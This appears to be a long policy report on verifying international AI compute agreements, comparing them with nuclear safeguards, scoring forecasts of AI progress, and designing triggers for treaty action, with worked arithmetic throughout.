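Each state would declare its AI chips by serial number and location. Inspectors would compare the list with manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use, and then visit sites to examine a random sample of chips. If a state used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 230 chips at random and could recognise such use would find at least one of those chips about 90% of the time (1 − 0.99²³⁰).

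Sampling works only for declared chips. The upper end of ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is larger than all of Colossus 2, and China could not declare smuggled chips without exposing the people who supplied them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue that export controls make countries less willing to cooperate. Controls give buyers a reason to hide chips, but lifting them would give up much of the American lead. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date might encourage disclosure while keeping the controls in place.

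Inspectors would then need to know what the declared chips had done. A developer could keep its training data, its settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. An inspector would choose a stretch of training between two saved copies, repeat it and check that it produced the later copy. If a run had 1,000 such stretches and the developer had falsified 100 of them, repeating 30 at random would expose the fraud about 96% of the time, using 3% of the original compute.

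This procedure can confirm that a declared run took place as described, but it cannot rule out a second, secret run on the same chips. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for all the hours the chips were working, using job logs like those Lifland wants companies to keep. They would also have to tolerate small differences in results, which a cheat might exploit, because large clusters don't always produce exactly the same numbers twice. Finally, they would need a computer that both states trusted and that could not leak the model.

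Several parts of a system for monitoring AI development abroad already exist, including satellite images, sales records and the logs that companies keep for their own purposes. But there is no international register of AI chips, and no inspectorate has the right to enter foreign data centres. Researchers are still working on how to make tamper-proof records of what a chip has done, and how to repeat a rival's training without learning its secrets.

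### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its material, and inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that started with 100 kg of plutonium, received 20 kg, shipped 15 kg and ended with 103 kg would have 2 kg missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a loss has to be to matter. They use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits, and can wipe surfaces with a cloth to find particles from undeclared work.

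Like nuclear material, AI chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, and inspectors can count them. But the same chip can serve customers or train a model, and neither use leaves particles that inspectors could sample. Every new bomb needs more nuclear material, whereas a finished model can be copied onto a few disks, so inspectors who found every chip could still miss some copies.

The IAEA's threshold quantities of nuclear material stay fixed because the physics doesn't change. But the compute needed for a dangerous AI capability keeps falling, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor sites too small to spot from above.

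The nuclear system also demands least from the most powerful states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards from states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agreement would have to begin with the United States and China, so arms control between Washington and Moscow may be a better precedent. Under New START, the two exchanged data on their missiles and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The precedent is imperfect, because AI models are much easier to copy than missiles.

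### Countries without access

For most governments, the more immediate problem is that they cannot examine models that may affect them. Bello argues that Canada and the EU should use their Montreal summit to jointly demand visibility, because the most capable models are often unreleased. Bello cites OpenAI, which in October 2026 published more than 700 mathematics manuscripts produced by an internal model and told Retraction Watch that roughly half were unconfirmed when published. Outsiders could check those proofs, but they would have no comparable way to check a claim that an unreleased model could not attack a power grid.

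Canada and the EU are in a relatively strong position. Both have institutes that could use the access, and the EU can make demands of any company that wants to sell in its market. The international network covers only 35 of the UN's 193 member states, even if every EU country is counted, and Kenya is the only one in Africa. Some countries outside the network, including China, test models themselves, but most have no public body that can do so. Knight points out in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that governments make expensive decisions using information from the companies they are trying to govern.

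A country with few specialists can still test AI products. France's evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to first identify the decision a test should inform, and to start with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute has described how to test a complete AI product instead of the model inside it. A health ministry could use this advice to test a medical chatbot in local languages without the developer's help, though such testing would not cover models that foreign laboratories have yet to release.

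Evaluators, companies and governments have good reasons to withhold some information. Detailed results on weapons or hacking could show an attacker which model to use and how to get round its safeguards. Leaked questions can also make a test worthless. Canada's institute, which otherwise argues for as much transparency as possible, therefore accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive datasets and methods of attack. Governments that receive a company's secrets may also support its competitors in their own country. States that learn about a foreign project from spies will rarely explain how they know.

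These objections apply mainly to sharing model weights, training methods and detailed test material. They are much weaker against sharing an overall result, its margin of error and the test conditions. A country without access could also write its own tests, for example in its own languages or on software that its hospitals use, and ask an institute with access to run them and return the scores. The country would have to trust the institute, and tests of critical systems might reveal its weaknesses, but it would still learn more than it can from a company's announcement.

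## How AI progress is forecast and how accurate the forecasts have been

Tests, company records and satellite images show what AI systems could do weeks or months ago. Lawmakers writing rules for the models of two years from now also need forecasts. Forecasters extend past trends, survey researchers, run forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, build mathematical models of AI development, or write scenarios. Enough of their predictions can now be checked to compare some of these methods. One-year forecasts of benchmark scores have been fairly accurate, three-year forecasts were mostly too low, and hardly anyone has checked how accurate forecasts of harm were.

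### Extending a trend

The simplest method takes a series of past measurements, fits a line or curve to them and continues it. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. If it keeps doubling at a fixed interval, then

growth = 2^(time elapsed / doubling time)

Over 24 months, a doubling time of seven months gives about 11-fold growth (2^(24/7)), while a doubling time of four months gives 64-fold growth (2^(24/4)). If today's best model handled two-hour tasks, the best model in two years would handle 22-hour tasks (about three working days) at the slower rate and 128-hour tasks (about three working weeks) at the faster one.

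The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons depends on the period measured, and it is unclear which rate forecasts should use. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Over two years, these rates give growth of about 13-fold, 48-fold and 300-fold. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up.

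The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts and uncertainty in how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would move a predicted date by only about five months if horizons double every four months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings.

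A change in the trend itself causes larger forecast errors. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores on its capabilities index between December 2021 and December 2025, testing 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. April 2024 fitted best. The leading score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an acceleration of 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

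A forecaster extending the old trend line in April 2024, when the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored about 127, would have predicted a score of 141 for mid-November 2025. OpenAI's o1 passed that level in December 2024, eleven months early, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Regulators who had planned around the forecast would have had less than half the time they expected.

Nobody could have identified the April 2024 change at the time, because distinguishing a new trend from a lucky run takes many later scores. Even with 17 record-setting models, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the change is March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI did not check whether a smoothly accelerating curve fits better than two lines. METR's evidence of a further acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 suggests that such changes are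 not rare.

A trend also doesn't show when it will end. METR fits an exponential partly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and notes that a curve that later levels off looks much the same at the start. Small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) predicted that the fast trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets. That prediction is becoming difficult to check. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

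Even a correct benchmark forecast can overstate how well AI will perform at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from capability scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 amounts to about 20 months of progress. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so adding a fixed 20-month delay to forecasts might still be too optimistic.

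### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance is neither right nor wrong when it happens. Researchers therefore judge forecasters over many questions, often with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will pass a test by June and a 30% chance that its developer will publish the weights. The model passes and the developer keeps the weights private. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09, so the score is 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the model had failed the test, the squared error on the 80%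 forecast would have been 0.64.

The score works badly for rare, one-off events. Suppose that each of 30 possible disasters has a true probability of 2%. One forecaster says 2% every time and another says 0.1%. There is a 55% chance that none of the disasters happens (0.98³⁰), and then the second forecaster gets the better score, even though they understated every risk by a factor of 20. More questions would eventually reveal the mistake, but a new technology arrives only once. Governments most need forecasts of this kind, such as the probability that an AI system helps someone release a pathogen.

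### Surveys of researchers

Surveys collect the opinions of people who build or study AI and produce a distribution of forecast dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

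Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest series of such surveys. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in the survey they published in 2018 and 2047 in their 2023 survey. The expected date moved 14 years earlier in the seven years between the two rounds of questions. The review leaves open whether researchers had learned from events or were continuing an old habit of predicting such AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

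The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than seven years of news does. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, one question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2047. A similar question asked about every occupation instead of every task, and the median answer was 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together. A minister who had read only one of these answers would have a very different sense of urgency depending on which it was.

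It is too early to check either date, but some shorter-term forecasts can be checked, and at least one was too late. The median forecast in the first of these surveys, from 2016, was that AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but chatbots could do this by 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its expert panel to get around this problem. The same people answer new questions over time, so researchers can follow how individuals change their minds and score their forecasts once the outcomes are known (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel runs monthly surveys for three years and includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between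 them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median hides much of this disagreement and uncertainty, but most of the forecasts are for far less progress than the heads of AI companies predict.

In one of the panel's early surveys, in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. The forecast gets a fairly good Brier score of 0.16. But an expert who gave 60% by 2040 almost certainly did not expect a solution within the next year or so, and the score does not penalise that error.

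A forecast about time horizons became outdated even faster. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, so more than 80% of the predicted increase had already happened with over seven months of the year left.

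The same survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast for the date was 2050. Together, these forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), which readers can easily miss if a headline gives only the date.

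The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented some answers as probabilities of an outcome, when the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the matter. The institute revised the report after readers pointed out the error, which shows that even specialists can easily confuse a forecast of events with a forecast of opinions.

### Tournaments and markets

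Forecasting tournaments score participants on their accuracy, and traders in prediction markets lose money when they are wrong. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 30 cents, traders as a group give the event about a 30% chance. Both methods reward accuracy rather than prominence. They work less well when few people take part, when a question's wording is ambiguous, or when traders would have to lock up their money for years.

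The best-known failure in AI forecasting concerns MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. In 2021, when the best model solved 6.9% of the problems, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for forecasters to predict future scores, with prize money for accuracy. The forecasters expected a top score of 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% that month. They had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that pace surprisingly fast.

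*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger tournament that followed within months. Over four months of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity in four stages. They earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had come due. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks or competitions.

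| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. A single result proves little, since events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen. Four large errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but they are not independent, because one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve would produce all of them.

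The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

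Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which such rules predict well. Still, any government office that pays for expert forecasts should compare them with a simple extrapolation, which costs almost nothing.

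The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. The people most worried about AI forecast about as accurately as those least worried. A good short-term record is therefore little reason to favour a forecaster's view of the long-term risk.

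AI systems now make forecasts too. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The best models had better Brier scores than the site's crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. In live tournaments, where the outcome cannot have leaked into a model's training data, a team of the best bots scored below a team of professionals in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the gap was widest in the last quarter. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professionals still led individual bots on the tournament organisers' current ranking. However, bots are cheap and could keep up to date hundreds of minor forecasts that no ministry would pay people to maintain.

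### The forecasts for 2025

Two groups made forecasts for the end of 2025 on several of the same benchmarks, so their results are easy to compare. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested six statistical methods on 38 older models and chose one for its forecasts. The chosen method uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. The other group was 421 people who answered an online survey from the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their results.

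| Benchmark | Best score at the start of 2025 | Statistical forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

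Both groups' forecasts were too high for software repair and much too low for cybersecurity. Apollo Research's forecast for RE-Bench was also far too low. It expected models to match the human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, and they did so about a year earlier than expected. However, that forecast assumed little elicitation effort, and the final result covers only five of the seven tasks. Apollo Research had also warned that its figures might be too conservative because its data came almost entirely from models that predated the new reasoning methods. The interval contained the actual date, but at nearly eight years it was too wide to help anyone decide when a law should take effect.

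The survey respondents came closer, but they were not a neutral sample. Most had some experience in AI, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. They did well on FrontierMath, but other forecasters overestimated progress on it. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, and even their lower quartile, 52%, was above the result. A crowd of 421 may be more reliable than one of 15, but a single question can't establish that.

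Apollo Research's method, the survey and the scenario "AI 2027" all predicted too high a score on software repair, so their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. Some survey respondents reasoned that companies train hard for this benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and remains puzzled that scores did not end up closer to 90%. On Cybench, by contrast, some respondents assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores that might draw scrutiny, and others did not extend the existing trend.

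### Models of AI development

An explicit model breaks progress into causes and puts a number on each. The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed one. It predicts when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", at which a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, also explains a simplified version with only three inputs:

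months to automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work today, U is the factor at which the milestone arrives, and d is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and used to work at OpenAI, estimated that u is 2, U is 20 and d is five months. On these estimates, u − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and the milestone falls in the spring of 2028.

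Nobody knows the inputs to this calculation well. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 estimated the current speed-up at 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A speed-up of 1.2 would move the date to the spring of 2029, and 1.04 would move it to the spring of 2030. The estimates of the current speed-up alone therefore spread the forecast over two and a half years, and the doubling time and the requirement of 20 are also open to question.

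The full model can also start from time horizons or from company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three starting points gave nearly the same date. This agreement would be more reassuring if different people had chosen the inputs independently, and the project team concedes that a wish to confirm existing opinions may have influenced the choices. Eli Lifland, a co-author and experienced forecaster, moves the model's dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He made a similar adjustment when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, choosing 2030 instead, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked more accurate.

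### Scenarios

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, often without saying how probable it is. "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research at a leading American company, and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the writers wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true in full. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. A detailed scenario is therefore almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but it can show connections that a list of probabilities would leave out.

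Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, a 2021 essay about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that, four years on, it read like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". A single success is weak evidence that the method works, because people remember the scenarios that turned out well and nobody has collected the forgotten ones.

The "AI 2027" scenario contains enough dated figures for its writers to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.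 The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the actual lead was two months at most.

The 65% figure comes from averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but almost half of those predictions concern computing power. Time horizons grew at almost exactly the rate of a central projection in the project's 2025 model, but at only two-thirds of the rate shown on a widely seen graph, because the graph contained an error. By August 2026, the project put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, though it had dropped some expired predictions from the comparison, so this result is not exactly comparable with the earlier one. In the scenario, China had merged its AI projects into a national effort by then, but in reality it had not.

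The writers' own forecasts have moved a long way since publication, first becoming later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, chiefly because METR's horizons were growing faster than expected. The forecasts changed little in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland had begun the year expecting an easier milestone in 2032.

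Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these revisions went in both directions, which is better than always postponing the date. But the November forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, which has a wide range and rests on unpublished evidence. It was also published quickly, with a warning of possible errors. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so it is an estimate of what is technically feasible, and a government would be misusing it by quoting it as a prediction of what will happen. A law that takes two years to pass would have needed several redrafts to keep up with the revisions made in 2026.

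Companies also make such forecasts. Anthropic, for example, has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a definite prediction, but estimates about a 6% chance that powerful AI, defined more precisely, will arrive by then. It also argues that it would have been better if Anthropic had made intermediate predictions. Without these, outsiders cannot judge the forecast until it is too late to use it.

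The forecasts of 2027 and the expert panel's 2050 differ partly because they use different definitions and were made months apart. They also reflect a disagreement that benchmark results are unlikely to resolve. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to replace human workers. Results on long, messy, real tasks would be a better test of who is right.

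### Revenue, risk levels and harm

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have a shorter and more mixed record. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have produced about $19 billion at most even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third among the 421 respondents, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The common belief is that enthusiasts make the opposite errors, overrating AI's usefulness and underrating its test scores.

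By contrast, the respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. A government that relied on this forecast would have overestimated how much public concern would help it regulate.

Most forecasts of AI's broader economic effects are too recent to judge, and it will be years before they can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for the US economy collected in March 2026. Even when the outcomes are known, economists may disagree about how much of a change in output or employment was due to AI.

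The closest thing to a track record for forecasts of harm is a set of four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. The ratings also reflect OpenAI's judgement about its models and do not measure whether anyone was hurt.

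The error on weapons matters most. Many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expert training, and Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biologists made a similar mistake in a separate study. It suspects that forecasts of real-world effects did worse partly because forecasters had less high-quality data to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more. Governments could track incidents of cyberattacks or fraud over time, adjusting for how widely people use AI. A catastrophe that has never happened has no incidents to count, so forecasters can only estimate the steps that might lead to it.

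## How assessments and forecasts could trigger international action

A forecast is useful to a government only if the government can act before it comes true. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, 64 months later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At the slower rate, 64 months contain about nine doublings:

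growth = 2^(64/7) ≈ 565

If the best model could manage one-minute tasks at the start, the best one at the end would manage tasks of more than nine hours. The faster rate would produce 16 doublings, or about 65,000-fold growth, though that rate describes only recent years.

The figure of 64 months is a little unfair to the EU, because the Commission's draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. The member states added some in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. Counting from then gives 44 months, or about six doublings and 78-fold growth. But the omission also shows that a slow procedure can start with rules that fail to cover what later matters most, since the models that worry regulators most today barely existed when the drafting began. Treaties can take even longer, as with the Kyoto Protocol, which took almost ten years from the start of negotiations in April 1995 to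 its entry into force in February 2005, enough for about 17 doublings at the seven-month rate.

Governments can work backwards from a danger to the moment when they have to start:

starting level = danger level / 2^(lead time/doubling time)

Suppose governments want a duty in force before any model can complete tasks that take an expert 160 hours, about a working month, and agreeing on it takes two years. If the task length doubles every seven months, they must start negotiating when the best model handles 15-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, they must start at 2.5 hours. With a one-year procedure, the starting points are 49 and 20 hours. Mistaking one of these growth rates for the other therefore shifts the starting point by a factor of six under the two-year procedure and 2.4 under the one-year procedure. Since the growth rate is hard to predict, shortening the procedure may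 help governments more than improving the forecast.

### When a forecast justifies acting

The simplest decision rule is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss that action would avert and C is the cost of acting. If L is 20 and C is 1, in any unit, the dividing line is 1/20, or 5%. A forecaster who puts the probability at 3% expects action to avert a loss of 0.6 and advises against it. One who says 30% expects it to avert a loss of 6 and advises acting at once. Disagreements of this size are common. Before AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so those two groups would also have fallen on opposite sides of the line.

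The disagreement matters less when the action is very cheap or very expensive. A duty to report test results might cost 0.1, which puts the threshold for acting at 0.5%, and both forecasters would support it. A long ban on training might cost 10, which puts the threshold at 50%, and both would oppose it. They disagree only about measures that cost between 0.6 and 6. Officials can therefore look for measures that both sides would accept, even if they cannot settle the argument about probabilities.

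Governments can also wait for better information. Suppose a study will establish for certain whether the danger is real, and let d be the chance that a real danger causes its harm before anyone can respond to the result. The expected cost of waiting is

p × (d × L + (1 − d) × C)

If the government waits for the study and the danger is real, it either suffers the loss or acts in time and pays for the action. If the danger is not real, it pays nothing. With d at 25%, waiting has an expected cost of 1.7 for the 30% forecaster, more than the cost of 1 for acting now. For the 10% forecaster, waiting costs about 0.6 and is the better choice. For the 3% forecaster, ignoring the danger has an expected cost of 0.6 and waiting for the result only 0.17, so on these numbers even this sceptic should be willing to pay up to 0.43 for the study.

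Real studies are less conclusive, which lowers their value. The formula also shows why a long lead time is so harmful. If a government needs five years to respond to a result, d may be close to 100%, and waiting for evidence is then almost as harmful as ignoring the danger. Governments that can act quickly lose less by waiting for better evidence, so people who worry about premature rules also have a reason to want a fast procedure.

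### From evidence to duty

An advisory report leaves every decision to governments. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. It assesses published research in cycles of five to seven years, and governments approve the main summaries line by line. Approval takes days of argument, but governments then find it hard to disown the findings. The IPCC defines its terms for uncertainty ("likely" means a probability of at least 66%). It projects warming for several levels of emissions but doesn't say how probable each level is.

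IPCC reports have influenced law. After the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the UK's climate advisers recommended a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament adopted it in 2019. But IPCC reports don't oblige any country to cut its emissions, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990.

A review date obliges governments to look at the evidence again, but not to change anything. Parties to the Paris climate agreement take stock every five years, and at the seven-month rate there would be between eight and nine doublings in that time. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests quarterly or half-yearly reviews for public institutions that use AI. Ministers could hardly hold treaty conferences that often, but a technical committee could meet every quarter.

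Governments can also commit in advance to act when a measurement reaches a set value. Xavier proposes such "if-then" triggers, under which certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Aid agencies already use forecasts in this way. In the systems the UN Panel describes, a forecast of drought or crop failure triggers payments to households before the crisis arrives, and evidence from 12 countries suggests that people eat better as a result. However, forecasters have far less experience with AI than with drought, for which they have decades of weather records. A false alarm that stopped a company's training run would also be much more expensive than one that sent money to poor families who needed it less urgently.

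Triggers can leave room for judgement. The head of the World Health Organization declares an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. In January 2020 the committee was divided over the new coronavirus and advised waiting, and the declaration came a week later. Judgement protects against faulty measurements, but it brings back some of the delay and political pressure that a trigger is supposed to remove.

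The fourth method is to put the numbers in a technical annex that the parties can change without negotiating a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does this. At least every four years, the parties reassess their controls using reports from expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. They can then "adjust" the limits for any chemical already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, they may decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every party without ratification, normally six months after formal notice. The 1987 text would have halved the use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a phase-out by 1996 in rich countries.

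The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure cannot add new chemicals. Adding hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that industry had adopted as replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, took a full amendment in 2016, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In an AI treaty modelled on the Protocol, lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would be an adjustment, while replacing compute with pretraining loss would be an amendment. Measures of AI become outdated so quickly that the drafters would probably want the annex procedure to cover both kinds of change.

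They would also want a faster procedure. The parties must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before they meet, so the procedure takes about a year. In that time, the task length would grow between threefold and eightfold. The Protocol also had other advantages that an agreement on AI would lack. Parties could limit a single quantity, tonnes of gas, and industry had found substitutes. With AI, the capability that governments would limit is often the one customers pay for.

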